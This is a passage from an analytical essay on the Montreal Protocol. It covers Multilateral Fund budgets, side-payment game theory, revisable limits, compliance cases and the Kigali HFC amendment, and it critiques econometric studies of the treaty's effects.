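| Period | New contributions | Total, with money carried over and interest |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | 240 | 240 |
| 1994–1996 | 455 | 510 |
| 2003–2005 | 474 | 573 |
| 2012–2014 | 400 | 450 |
| 2021–2023 | 475 | 540 |
| 2024–2026 | 526 | 965 |
| 2027–2029 | 360 | 695 |

The parties settled the latest budget in Kigali in the early hours of 7 November 2026, after what the Ozone Secretariat calls intensive negotiations. The new contributions are the lowest since the Fund's first three years, even without adjusting for inflation. According to allAfrica, TEAP's latest estimate of the need was between $1,230 million and $1,692 million, so the agreed budget covers little more than half of the lower figure. Many delegates said the budget did not match real needs, according to EcoPortal's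 *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

Donors had a reason to pay less, because the $335 million carried over was more than a third of the previous budget. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that at talks in Bangkok in July 2026, Australia and the United States said the last budget had far exceeded what Article 5 countries needed. Recipients replied that their needs were growing. Unspent money may mean that donors gave too much, or that governments and agencies were slow to prepare projects.

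It has become uncertain whether the United States will keep paying. In July 2025 Congress cancelled about $9 billion in spending it had already approved. This included tens of millions of dollars connected with the treaty, much of it meant for the Fund, according to E&E News' *Congress puts Montreal Protocol funding on the chopping block*. A House bill for the 2026 fiscal year then proposed ending all American funding for the treaty, although E&E News' *House bill for State Department funding guts climate programs* said that the United States was not expected to withdraw. If the United States pays the maximum share of 22%, it owes about $79 million of the new contributions. If it pays nothing, the other donors would have to pay 28% more to make up the difference.

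Some American companies want the payments to continue. Kevin Fay, who represented an alliance of CFC producers and users in 1986, now leads a successor to it. He argues in E&E News' *5 things to know about Trump's attacks on the Montreal Protocol* that American support for the international process helps promote American technology and jobs. A grant to a factory in a developing country often pays for equipment or chemicals from a company in a donor country, so part of the money returns to donor countries.

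### The smallest payment that works

Suppose that cutting CFCs costs a country 10 and brings it benefits of 6. If it stays out of the treaty, it loses 2 in trade. Other countries together gain 9 from its cut.

Without a payment, the country gets −4 by joining and −2 by staying out, so it stays out. A payment of 2 makes the two choices equal, and a larger one makes joining better. The other countries gain 9 from the cut, so they will pay any amount below 9.

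| Payment | Country's result if it joins | Other countries' gain after paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 9 |
| 2 | −2 | 7 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 5.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | −1 |

If the other countries pay 2, the smallest payment, they keep the whole surplus of 7. A payment of 5.5 splits the surplus equally, leaving each side 3.5 better off than without an agreement.

With the smallest payment, the threat of lost trade also raises a question of fairness. Leaving aside what it gains from other countries' cuts, a country that receives 2 ends up with −2, compared with 0 if there were no treaty. It joins only because the treaty has made staying out just as bad. It would need 4 to be no worse off than before.

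Covering the whole cost of a cut can be too expensive for donors. In the last row, they would refuse to pay 10 for something worth 9 to them. The Multilateral Fund does not subtract a recipient's health benefits when it calculates incremental cost. Donors were willing to pay on that basis, which suggests that they valued the cuts at more than their full cost.

The Fund reduced free riding by developing countries, but donors still have to agree on who pays, and they can free ride on one another. If the gain of 9 is spread evenly over nine countries, none of them will pay 2 alone for a benefit of 1. If they split the bill equally, each pays about 0.22. But if one refuses, the other eight still gain by paying 0.25 each, so the ninth can keep its benefit for nothing. The trade ban does not prevent this, because a country that stops contributing remains a party.

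### Whether developing countries settled for too little

*Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theoretic analysis of the Protocol, argues that developing countries had a relatively strong bargaining position on side payments but did not exploit it. It compares what countries would do without a binding agreement with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard prediction of how two sides would divide the gains from a deal. If the two sides can transfer money freely, that solution gives each half the surplus, which means a payment of 5.5 in the example above.

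The example needs different numbers to resemble the position of China and India. Suppose the country values its own benefit at 1 rather than 6, and its cut is worth 40 to the others rather than 9. The country still loses 2 in trade by staying out. If donors cover its whole cost of 10, it ends up with 1, which is 3 better than staying out, and the donors gain 30. Splitting the total gain of 33 equally would require a payment of 23.5. Recovering its costs thus gives the country only about a tenth of the value its participation creates.

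China and India might not have been able to obtain much more. To carry out a threat to expand CFC production, they would have had to invest in factories just as export markets were closing and substitutes were becoming cheaper, and they would have damaged the ozone layer over their own territory too. American officials who feared setting a precedent for climate change would have found a payment above cost even harder to accept. Developing countries also won non-financial benefits, notably an equal say in how the Fund spends its money.

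*Who will win the ozone game?* also describes the ten-year grace period as a cause of instability. A country that spends ten years building CFC factories has more to lose when it has to make its cuts. In the first example, if the cost rises from 10 to 14, the smallest payment that keeps the country in the treaty rises from 2 to 6. If the cost rises above 17, no payment satisfies both sides. By the time the country's cuts are due, the industrial countries have made their own and can hardly reverse them.

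Consumption in China and India rose steeply during the grace period, as this argument implies, but the treaty did not break down. Article 5 countries had ended nearly all reported CFC use by the 2010 deadline, although scientists later traced illegal emissions of CFC-11 to eastern China. By then substitutes had become much cheaper, and the Fund was paying for the conversion. The grace period might have been unstable without the Fund, as in the 1987 treaty, but the Fund was added soon afterward.

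### Why payments and threats may need each other

*Reducing greenhouse gas emissions by use of game theory* (Farmer, 2011) reports that Barrett credits the treaty's success to combining a carrot, the payments, with a stick, the threat to restrict trade. In the first example, the threat alone fails because the country would rather lose 2 from trade restrictions than lose 4 by joining. Payment alone works but costs donors at least 4. With both, donors can get the country to join by paying 2. A small exporting country that stands to lose 5 in trade would join without any payment, so the threat also reduces the number of countries that donors have to pay.

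Payments alone also give donors no reason to stay in a treaty. A rich country could leave, save both its contribution and the cost of its own cuts, and still benefit from what the others paid for. The trade ban makes leaving expensive, but it does not make a party that stays pay its contributions.

Barrett contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol, which China and India joined only because it did not require them to cut emissions. Russia and other former communist countries joined after receiving more emission allowances than they needed. The surplus was a kind of side payment because these countries could sell it, but it rewarded joining rather than cutting emissions. The ozone treaty's grace period had a similar weakness in its first years, but the exemption had an end date and the Fund paid for specific reductions.

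In 2011 Barrett expected the same combination to work for HFCs, and in 2016 the parties agreed to limit them. Nearly all parties have met their first HFC targets, and production and consumption in Article 5 countries began to fall in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). By October 2026 the Fund had approved first-stage HFC plans for 91 countries, worth $174.5 million. The ban on trading HFCs with countries outside the amendment does not begin until 2033, well after the funding started. This timing supports those who stress payments, although governments may have ratified early because they knew the ban was coming.

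### The danger of paying for inflated output

Paying for reductions may encourage people to create something to reduce. If the Fund had promised to convert any CFC factory, investors could have built new ones and had donors pay to convert them. The committee therefore refused to pay to convert CFC factories built after 25 July 1995. The cut-off for HCFC factories became 21 September 2007, and the parties chose 1 January 2020 for HFCs. TEAP explains that the Fund also agrees on a starting level of consumption with each country and counts reductions from there, so later growth does not earn the country more money.

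Baselines create a similar temptation. The HFC baseline for most Article 5 countries is their average HFC use in 2020–2022 plus 65% of their earlier baseline for HCFCs. The parties agreed on this formula in 2016, so governments knew in advance which years would count. A country that used 30 extra units in one of the three years would permanently raise its baseline by 10 units.

Even without such manoeuvres, the formula leaves a lot of room for HFC use to grow. If a country used 100 units of HFCs a year and its HCFC baseline was also 100, its HFC baseline is 165. After the first required cut of 10%, it may still use 148.5, nearly 50% more than before. TEAP found that HFC production in China and India was already well below the level that the first cut requires. Negotiators deliberately added the HCFC allowance to make room for factories switching from HCFCs to HFCs, so this finding doesn't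 show that either country inflated its figures.

The generous baselines became an issue in the talks over the 2027–2029 budget. In Bangkok, TEAP confirmed to the United States that it had estimated the cost of reductions from countries' baselines rather than from what they used. If a country has a baseline of 165 but uses 100, donors who pay for reductions from the baseline may be paying for cuts that nobody has to make. Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States wanted estimates based on actual use, and the American delegation called TEAP's scenarios "maximalist".

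The best-known abuse of this kind happened under the Kyoto Protocol. Factories that make HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a waste gas that warms the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under Kyoto's carbon market, factories in developing countries earned credits for destroying HFC-23, and the credits were worth many times what the destruction cost. Some factories produced more of the gas when they could earn credits for destroying it. The Multilateral Fund also pays for destroying HFC-23, but it covers the cost of the work rather than paying the value of the avoided warming, so factories have little reason to make more of the gas.

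This is also an argument against the larger payments that developing countries might have won in 1990. A grant of 23.5 for a cut that costs 10 would have divided the gains more equally, but it would also have made it profitable to build CFC factories just to collect the grant. Even when payments cover only the cost of a cut, the parties still need to check what factories emit. In Kigali in November 2026, the parties were still trying to explain why the atmosphere contains more HFC-23 than countries' reports account for, and asked their scientific panel for further analysis.

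## The view that adjustable limits made deep cuts possible

The developing countries that joined in the early 1990s accepted a complete phase-out of CFCs, which governments had not been willing to agree to in 1987. Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental law and policy, argues in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the Protocol succeeded because the parties kept revising it. He credits how quickly they tightened the original limits and the wave of innovation that followed, rather than the original limits themselves. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, told a Senate committee that the treaty was deliberately designed to change over time rather than to be a one-time solution.

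The United States had sought cuts of up to 95%, but the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union opposed strong controls. They probably would not have joined a treaty that demanded a phase-out in 1987. The 50% cut they accepted was far too small. Benedick recalls that chlorine in the stratosphere had reached about three parts per billion. Scientists concluded soon after the signing that the ozone hole would be permanent unless chlorine fell to about two. The 50% cut was therefore useful mainly if it led to deeper cuts.

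### How the parties revise the limits

UNEP's *Article 6* requires the parties to review their limits at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. UNEP set up four panels in 1988, on atmospheric science, the effects of ozone loss, technology, and economics, according to its *Assessment Panels*. The last two merged in 1990 to form the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP). *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons*, a chapter of Parson's 2003 book on the ozone treaties, treats the panels as central to the parties' ability to respond to new knowledge.

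The parties can make an adjustment to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The treaty's secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must try to reach consensus and may vote only as a last resort. An adjustment binds every party without ratification, normally six months after formal notification. A government can opt out only by leaving the treaty.

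Under the 1987 text in UNEP's *Article 2*, an adjustment put to a vote needed support from two-thirds of the parties voting, accounting for at least half of the parties' total consumption. The United States and the European Community could therefore block one together. The London Amendment, in UNEP's *Annex II* (1990), replaced the consumption test with separate majorities among developing and industrial countries. If all 198 parties voted today, an adjustment would need 132 votes. Developing countries could supply these alone, but the adjustment would still fail without a majority of industrial countries. The parties have always agreed on adjustments without a vote, but the rule still affects the talks because a few reluctant governments know that the others could outvote them.

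UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists seven meetings between 1990 and 2018 at which the parties made adjustments. Some were minor, such as the 1995 change that lowered one figure in the formula for industrial countries' HCFC limits from 3.1% to 2.8%, as the text published by the University of Oregon shows. Others were substantial, such as the 2007 change that required developing countries to end nearly all HCFC use by 2030 instead of 2040.

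Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Amendments can also take effect much more slowly than adjustments. The adjustments that the parties agreed to in London in June 1990 applied to all of them by March 1991. The amendment from the same meeting took effect in August 1992, and more than a quarter of the parties had still not ratified it in 1997.

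The parties can also exempt essential uses from a phase-out. They decided in 1992 that a use qualifies only if health, safety or the functioning of society depends on it and no feasible alternative exists. Asthma inhalers were the best-known case. These exemptions let governments agree to end CFC production before every use had a substitute. Critical-use exemptions later did much the same for methyl bromide.

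### From a 50% cut to a full phase-out

The 50% cut agreed in 1987 would apply automatically from July 1998 unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. Governments that doubted the science could try to stop the cut, but they would need a very large majority.

The parties never held that vote, because in London they replaced the schedule with the one in UNEP's *Annex I* (1990), and in Copenhagen they replaced that with the one in UNEP's *Annex I* (1992). These were the dates for industrial countries, with cuts measured from 1986 levels.

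| | Agreed in 1987 | Agreed in 1990 | Agreed in 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Freeze** | July 1989 | July 1989 | July 1989 |
| **20% cut** | July 1993 | – | – |
| **50% cut** | July 1998 | 1995 | – |
| **75% cut** | – | – | 1994 |
| **85% cut** | – | 1997 | – |
| **Full phase-out** | – | 2000 | 1996 |

The revisions greatly reduced the total amount of CFCs an industrial country could use. From July 1989 to the end of 2000, the first schedule would have allowed 9.25 times the country's 1986 use, while the second allowed about seven times and the third five times. The first schedule would also have allowed half of the 1986 amount every year after that, bringing the total to about 34 times 1986 use by 2050. These totals leave out essential uses and the limited amounts that factories in industrial countries could make for developing countries until 2010.

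NOAA lists a major scientific assessment in the year before each of the London meeting, the Copenhagen meeting and the 1995 adjustments. The panels were due to report before such reviews, so the timing alone does not show that their findings caused the cuts. But the evidence had changed a great deal. The Ozone Trends Panel had found losses over populated regions that earlier models had not predicted, and engineers were finding substitutes faster than expected.

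### Why revisable limits are easier to accept

A government might refuse a strict treaty but join one that could become just as strict. Suppose a full phase-out by all parties is worth 10 to a country, and its own phase-out is equally likely to cost 6 or 16, depending on how well substitutes work. The expected cost is 11, so a treaty that requires an immediate phase-out is worth −1 to the country, which does better with no treaty, worth 0.

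Now suppose the treaty begins with a partial cut that is worth 4, costs 3 and reveals how expensive the rest will be. If substitutes are cheap, the parties complete the phase-out and the country gets 10 minus 6, or 4. If substitutes are expensive, the parties stop at the partial cut and the country gets 4 minus 3, or 1. The expected value of joining is 2.5.

| | Substitutes are cheap | Substitutes are expensive | Expected value |
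|---|---|---|---|
| **Phase-out required at once** | 4 | −6 | −1 |
| **Partial cut, then a decision** | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |

But adjustments bind everyone, so a country with high costs may still have to complete the phase-out because the others want to continue. If a high-cost country has a chance *q* of being bound in this way, the expected value of joining is 2.5 − 3.5*q*, so joining remains worthwhile as long as *q* is less than about 71%. The separate majorities and the essential-use exemptions make this outcome less likely or less costly, so they also make the first step safer.

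### Why companies invested in limits that could change

Adjustable limits can reassure governments but worry investors. Suppose a factory for a CFC substitute costs $100 million and will earn $160 million if the limits on CFCs last, but nothing if governments drop them. The company should build it only if it thinks the limits have more than a 62.5% chance of lasting. A treaty whose limits were as likely to loosen as to tighten would not have been enough to justify the investment.

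Companies had good reason to expect the limits to tighten. The 50% cut would take effect by default, and many people were calling for more. Benedick says the certainty that the CFC market would shrink drew private money and talent into finding alternatives. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair in Washington for CFC substitutes. Each company that invested in substitutes then had a reason to oppose loosening the limits, since its new factory depended on them.

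The technology panel made the next cuts easier to judge. In 1979 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25% at any price, and the National Academy of Sciences put the maximum at 50%. Governments lacked the technical knowledge to challenge industry's claims. The new panel recruited engineers, mostly from companies that used CFCs, and divided them into groups for refrigerants, solvents, foams and other uses. It excluded CFC producers until 1990 because negotiators did not trust them. Members knew enough about one another's work to challenge exaggerated claims, and many had reason to because they worked for competing companies.

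Companies sent their experts because they needed help meeting the 50% cut, especially in the United States, which had already given up the aerosols that were easiest to replace. Parson reports that the panel often found faster cuts possible, and that its estimates usually proved accurate or slightly cautious.

He also says that private reductions were so far ahead of the limits that regulation seemed almost unnecessary. This could mean that industry would have abandoned CFCs anyway, but Parson found that the panel did poor work when participants thought they could block further controls. Companies cooperated most when they expected the limits to tighten, so the limits mattered even when companies were ahead of them.

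### The temptation to hold back

A country that expects to be asked for deeper cuts may hide how much it can cut. Suppose a country has a limit of 80 tonnes but could cheaply cut to 50. If the other parties would respond to that cut by lowering its limit to 50, it may prefer to keep using 80 and say further cuts are too difficult. Economists call this the ratchet effect and studied it in Soviet factories, where managers who beat a production target could expect a higher one the next year.

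A similar problem arises in Harstad's models of climate agreements. There, countries invest less in clean technology when an agreement will soon be renegotiated, because a country that can cut emissions cheaply is likely to be asked to cut more.

The ozone treaty reduced this danger by setting the same percentage cuts for all industrial countries. If 100 countries share a limit that follows their average use, a country that cuts an extra 30 tonnes lowers the limit by only 0.3 tonnes. The technology panel also judged what was feasible from evidence across whole industries, so a single government gained little by claiming that cuts were difficult. Most importantly, companies that sold substitutes wanted stricter limits, which gave their governments a reason to ask for them.

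### Why the same approach stalled on climate change

Governments also planned to strengthen the climate treaties over several rounds, with regular scientific assessments, but the Kyoto Protocol did not lead to anything like the London and Copenhagen cuts. Several scholars interviewed for GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* point out that ozone was an easier problem, with few producers and substitutes close at hand. But Kelsey (2014) argues in *The Green Spiral* that difficulty alone cannot explain why places such as Denmark and California adopted strict climate rules on their own.

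Kelsey thinks the difference comes from how industry responds to the first round of limits. In her account, the 1987 limits led some large producers to invest in substitutes, which changed what the American and British governments wanted and made the 1990 cuts possible. Those cuts then pushed nearly all other major producers to invest before the 1992 meeting. Countries whose companies adapted early, such as Britain, supported strict limits sooner than countries whose companies adapted late, such as France. Kyoto's limits were too weak to restructure industry in the United States or China, so governments faced much the same opposition in the next round.

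If Kelsey is right, a first step has to be mild enough for governments to sign but strong enough to make companies invest. Benedick (2001) similarly says in *Environmental Decision Making and Multilateral Environmental Agreements* that the ozone targets challenged industry without being unrealistic. Such targets are easier to recognise afterwards than to plan. In 1987, for example, nobody knew that substitutes would arrive as quickly as they did.

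### Helping countries that miss their targets

Stricter limits made it more likely that some countries would miss them. The parties adopted a temporary procedure for such cases in 1990 and a permanent one in 1992. A party can report itself or another party, and the secretariat can raise a case. A committee of ten parties examines the case and makes recommendations, and the full meeting of the parties decides. Responses range from technical and financial help, through a formal caution, to the suspension of rights under the treaty, such as trade. The parties have usually relied on help and a plan with dates, and have kept trade measures as a threat.

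Russia was the hardest early case. In 1995 its government said it could not end CFC production by January 1996 and asked for more time. The parties kept the deadline and, over Russia's objections, tied international help to detailed reports and restrictions on its exports. Because Russia counted as an industrial country, it could not use the Multilateral Fund. The Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund, instead provided about $60 million to convert factories that used CFCs. In 1998 donor governments agreed, through the World Bank, to pay for closing the plants that made CFCs. Production stopped at the end of 2000, almost five years late.

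Penalties work best on a government that can comply but would rather not. Russia's economy had collapsed, and a complete trade ban might have driven its producers further into the black market, where smugglers were already selling CFCs. Financial help for a country that misses its targets may lead others to miss theirs in the hope of being paid. The parties limited this risk by paying for specific projects and demanding evidence of progress.

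### Illegal CFC-11 from eastern China

The procedure depends on governments reporting honestly or on someone noticing when the reports are wrong. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, although countries were reporting almost no production. The increase was about 4% of emissions at their peak in the late 1980s, but it was clear evidence of new production.

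NOAA's measurements at remote sites pointed to eastern Asia. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues compared wind patterns with concentrations measured on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. They traced about 7,000 tonnes of the annual increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, an environmental group, had also found 18 Chinese companies that admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam.

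Chinese authorities inspected more than a thousand companies, destroyed illegal stocks and increased monitoring. By 2019 global emissions were about 18,000 tonnes a year lower than their recent level, and emissions from eastern China had returned to roughly their level before 2013. The timing suggests exposure and domestic enforcement ended most of the illegal production. The parties discussed the problem and asked their panels to investigate, but did not impose trade sanctions.

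The episode also shows that tightening limits can make violations more tempting. Foam makers had been using HCFC-141b, which the parties were phasing out faster after 2007. As it became scarcer and more expensive, CFC-11, which was banned but cheaper, became more attractive. Atmospheric scientists found the violation because CFC-11 mixes through the air and has no significant natural source. They were also lucky to have monitoring stations downwind. Much of the world has few such stations, so a similar increase elsewhere might have been much harder to trace.

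### Extending the treaty to HFCs

By the 2000s, emissions of HFCs were growing fast enough to become a serious climate problem. Scientists estimated that phasing them down could avoid up to half a degree Celsius of warming by 2100. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding HFCs to the treaty in 2009. India and the Gulf states were among the countries that resisted, partly because they feared that substitutes would be expensive or work poorly in hot climates. The parties did not agree on the Kigali Amendment, which gave these countries later deadlines, until October 2016.

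| | First limit | Later cuts | Final cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Most industrial countries** | 10% cut in 2019 | 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 85% in 2036 |
| **China and most developing countries** | Freeze in 2024 | 10% in 2029, 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040 | 80% in 2045 |
| **India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states** | Freeze in 2028 | 10% in 2032, 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042 | 85% in 2047 |

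Much of industry supported the amendment. As with CFCs, the leading producers expected to sell the replacements. Honeywell and Chemours, which took over DuPont's refrigerant business in 2015, were already selling newer refrigerants that have much less effect on the climate. The US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and the main trade association for air-conditioning makers all backed ratification. The Senate approved the amendment in 2022 with more than 20 Republican votes.

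With the Kigali Amendment, the parties applied the treaty's methods to a problem its first negotiators had not set out to solve. The process is much slower, though, when countries have to ratify the result. In 2007, the parties took about six months to agree on a faster HCFC phase-out, which then bound all of them without ratification. The Kigali Amendment took seven years to negotiate and more than two to take effect, and 22 of the 198 parties had still not ratified it by November 2026. Those that have ratified it can now tighten the HFC limits by adjustment.

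## How much the treaty itself changed

The accounts disagree about whether countries would have cut CFCs as much without the Protocol, and whether countries joined because others had. Statistics might help to settle both questions. In Barrett's tipping model, a country's decision to join depends on whether others have joined, whereas a country for which cutting was a dominant strategy would have joined whatever the others did.

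Economists have studied the treaty's effect using data on emissions, production and ratification dates. Because companies kept most national production figures confidential, much of the disagreement between studies comes from how each one estimated the missing figures.

### Whether the early cuts were voluntary

Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, used World Resources Institute estimates to compare countries' CFC emissions in 1986 and 1989. They asked whether the cuts fitted the pattern economic theory predicts when each country decides for itself how much to contribute to something that benefits all.

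According to the theory, contributions rise in a straight line with national income. Suppose all governments have the same preferences, and each spends on ozone protection until another dollar would be worth more elsewhere. Because they share the same ozone layer, every country that contributes keeps the same amount for everything else. If that amount is 60, a country with an income of 100 spends 40 on ozone protection and a country with 80 spends 20. A country with less than 60 spends nothing on it.

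In reality, tastes differ between countries, so Murdoch and Sandler allowed for political and civil freedoms and for latitude, since ozone loss is worse far from the equator. After that, cuts rose almost in a straight line with income, and they concluded that countries had acted independently. In an earlier version, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, Sandler and Murdoch (1994) suggested that the treaty might be "more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation".

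Few countries had ratified the treaty by 1989, yet those that had not ratified it cut their emissions by 41% on average. Developing countries cut theirs by more than 45%, although the treaty required less of them. If these figures are right, legal obligations cannot explain the cuts.

They may not be right. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found that most of the emission figures were estimates that filled gaps in the data. They showed larger cuts than governments had reported to UNEP, and the institute's method of estimating them seems to have created the link with income. For example, if a database estimates emissions from the size of a country's economy, large economies will appear to make large cuts whether or not they did. When Wagner repeated the analysis with the UNEP figures, the straight line disappeared.

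Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that governments had to act on the institute's estimates, which were the information available at the time. But estimates for 1989 could not have guided decisions made before then, and the cuts to explain are the ones countries actually made. Their stronger reply is that large producers probably stockpiled CFCs before switching to substitutes. The UNEP figures include those stocks, although nobody had yet released them, and so may understate the early cuts.

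Even with perfect data, the test could not distinguish voluntary cuts from cuts under a treaty. If a treaty required every country to cut by 20%, a rich country that used 100 units would cut 20, and a poor one that used 10 would cut 2. Cuts would then rise with income because rich countries used more CFCs.

Another problem is that Murdoch and Sandler measured what countries did before they had to do anything, since the treaty's first limit, a freeze, began in July 1989. Their results cannot show whether governments would have ended CFC production in 1996 without a treaty. Even the cuts before 1989 may have been influenced by the treaty, because governments knew from September 1987 what the limits would be.

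Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, argue that the treaty caused the cuts in developing countries. These countries had a reason to cut quickly, because they had to use less than 0.3 kg of CFCs per person to qualify for later deadlines and financial help. That may explain the cuts in a few countries with relatively heavy use. But China and India were already far below the limit, and their use of CFCs and halons rose steeply between 1986 and 1994. Some of the cuts that Swanson and Mason try to explain may exist only in the institute's estimates.

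### A forecast of production without the treaty

Swanson and Mason's main contribution is a forecast to 2050. It extends the way countries behaved between 1976 and 1988, when governments knew that CFCs might destroy ozone but had no treaty limits to meet.

Their data cover the production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 29 countries. They expected production per person to rise as poor countries grew richer, then to fall as people became rich enough to put more value on protecting the ozone layer. Economists call this pattern an environmental Kuznets curve. With income per person, *y*, in thousands of 1986 dollars, the part of their equation that depends on income is

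3.56*y* − 0.111*y*²

This peaks when *y* is 3.56 ÷ (2 × 0.111), or about 16. By this estimate, countries began to reduce production only once income passed about $16,000 per person.

Most of the world was much poorer than that. In the forecast, annual CFC production in 2050 is 2.3 to 2.8 times its 1988 level, depending on economic growth. The richest countries stop making CFCs, while the poorest group's share of production rises from less than 20% to more than 75%.

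The treaty therefore had different effects on rich and poor countries. By about 2020, the richest countries would have cut as much on their own as the Protocol required, so for them the treaty brought the end of CFCs forward by roughly a quarter of a century. In the poorest countries, production without the treaty was still growing at the end of the forecast. If this is broadly correct, Sunstein could be right that the United States had reason to act alone, and the treaty could still have prevented most of the CFC production that would otherwise have occurred.

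The exact numbers are not very reliable. Only the United States and Canada had incomes above the estimated peak, and both had banned CFC aerosols in the 1970s, so the downward half of the curve may mostly reflect those bans. Neither income term is statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

The production figures are also doubtful. Swanson and Mason had no national data for most countries, so they divided the world total according to how much each country made of two related chemicals, the plastic PVC and the solvent trichloroethylene. They judged the results reasonable after checking them against American figures and 1986 reports to UNEP. Yet in their estimates, Finland, which had no CFC industry to protect, produced 1.7 times as much per person as the United States, while Britain, the home of ICI, produced less than a quarter as much as the United States. China is missing, and India's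 population is listed as 172 million, about a fifth of the real number.

A forecast based on the years before 1988 also leaves out the Ozone Trends Panel's report of March 1988 and the large fall in the price of substitutes that followed. Both would have reduced CFC use somewhat even without a treaty. It is unclear how much of this reduction to subtract from the treaty's effect, because the treaty probably helped to make substitutes cheaper. Dugoua found that research on substitutes more than doubled after 1987.

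The forecast errs in the other direction by leaving out China and any country that had not started making CFCs by 1988. Its most important claim, that growth would have come from poorer countries, fits what happened in China and India while the treaty still allowed their CFC use to grow.

### Producing more before the limits began

A treaty can affect production before anyone signs it. Companies that expect cuts to be set as a percentage of a recent year's output have a reason to produce more in that year, as with the HFC baselines.

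World production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell by about 3.5% a year between 1974 and 1982, then grew by about 6% a year until 1987. In *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2005) tested whether companies had expanded production because they expected a treaty. They treated the United States as one player and the other main producers, mostly in Western Europe and Japan, as another. Using annual data from 1958 to 1987, they estimated how many tonnes each player added when the other made one tonne more, allowing for national income and the price of oil.

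| Extra tonnes for each tonne added by the other player | 1958–1974 | 1975–1982 | 1983–1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Other producers | 1.06 | 1.69 | 1.78 |

Auffhammer and colleagues conclude that producers outside the United States expanded in anticipation of the treaty while American producers held back. They estimate that these changes added about 200,000 tonnes of CFCs in the four years before the Protocol, roughly 1% of all CFCs ever made.

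The table suggests that most of this had another cause. The response of the other producers rose by 0.63 between the first two periods and by only 0.09 after that. Nobody was negotiating limits for most of 1975–1982, and Auffhammer and colleagues attribute the earlier rise to the American aerosol ban, which other countries' producers did not have to follow. Their estimate of 200,000 tonnes includes that earlier rise because it compares 1983–1987 with 1958–1974. Growing demand for refrigeration and electronics may account for some of the rest, since national income is only a rough measure of that demand.

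But if companies did inflate their output in 1986, some of the cuts that Murdoch and Sandler measured were smaller sacrifices than they appeared. A company that produced 120 tonnes that year instead of its usual 100 could report a cut of a sixth just by returning to normal.

### Whether countries joined because others had

Researchers have much better data on membership, because the date of every ratification is public, but the dates are hard to explain. If two countries that trade heavily with each other both ratified in early 1991, one may have followed the other, or both may have been waiting for the Fund that the parties created in June 1990.

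Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why Cooperate*, used a statistical model in which a country's decision to ratify depends on its own characteristics and possibly on other countries' decisions. Free riding would make a country less likely to ratify when others did, whereas trade ties would make it more likely to ratify when its main trading partners did.

Beron and colleagues rejected free riding as a reason for staying out of the Protocol, which suggests that countries were not facing an ordinary prisoner's dilemma when they decided whether to join. They also found little evidence that a country's largest trading partners influenced its decision, and concluded that most countries acted without regard to what others did. This counts against Barrett's tipping model.

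This evidence is limited because a model of which countries ratified does not use the order in which they ratified. A country that ratified in 1988 and its main customer that ratified in 1990 both appear simply as members. Governments may also have responded to what they expected their trading partners to do. The treaty's threshold for taking effect meant that exporters could assume their largest markets would join. If nearly every country expected this, comparing countries would reveal little about how much the expectation mattered.

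*Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) uses the ratification dates. In its model, each government repeatedly decides whether to join now or wait, and the benefit of membership grows over time. Other countries' ratifications can make joining more attractive (strategic complements) or less attractive (strategic substitutes). They are complements in the earlier example with 100 countries and a trade ban, since each new member increases the loss from staying out, and substitutes when there is free riding.

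Wagner found that ratifications of the Montreal Protocol were complements, meaning that one country's ratification encouraged others to ratify. *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022), a survey of studies like Wagner's, reports that this influence made countries ratify 12% faster on average, or 208 days sooner. Trade and economic dependence had the strongest effect, ahead of reputation and fairness.

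Studies of this kind separate countries' influence on each other from shared causes by comparing countries with different ties. Every developing country learned of the Fund's creation at the same time. If those whose main trading partners had already ratified joined sooner than similar countries whose partners had not, that news alone cannot explain the difference. Researchers usually weight each foreign ratification by trade value, distance or diplomatic ties, and rely on earlier ratifications because two countries deciding at the same time may influence each other.

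This does not remove causes that specifically affect trading partners. If American electronics companies stopped buying parts made with CFCs, the Asian countries that supplied them had a reason to give up CFCs and then ratify the treaty. In the data, those countries could appear to be following the United States.

A saving of 208 days, if it is 12% of the total, implies that countries took nearly five years on average to join. Barrett's model implies a much stronger effect, in which many countries would never have joined if too few others had. Wagner's model is less suited to testing this because the benefit of membership grows over time, which gives even isolated countries more reason to join. His estimate is good evidence that trade ties sped up membership, but weaker evidence that the treaty needed them.

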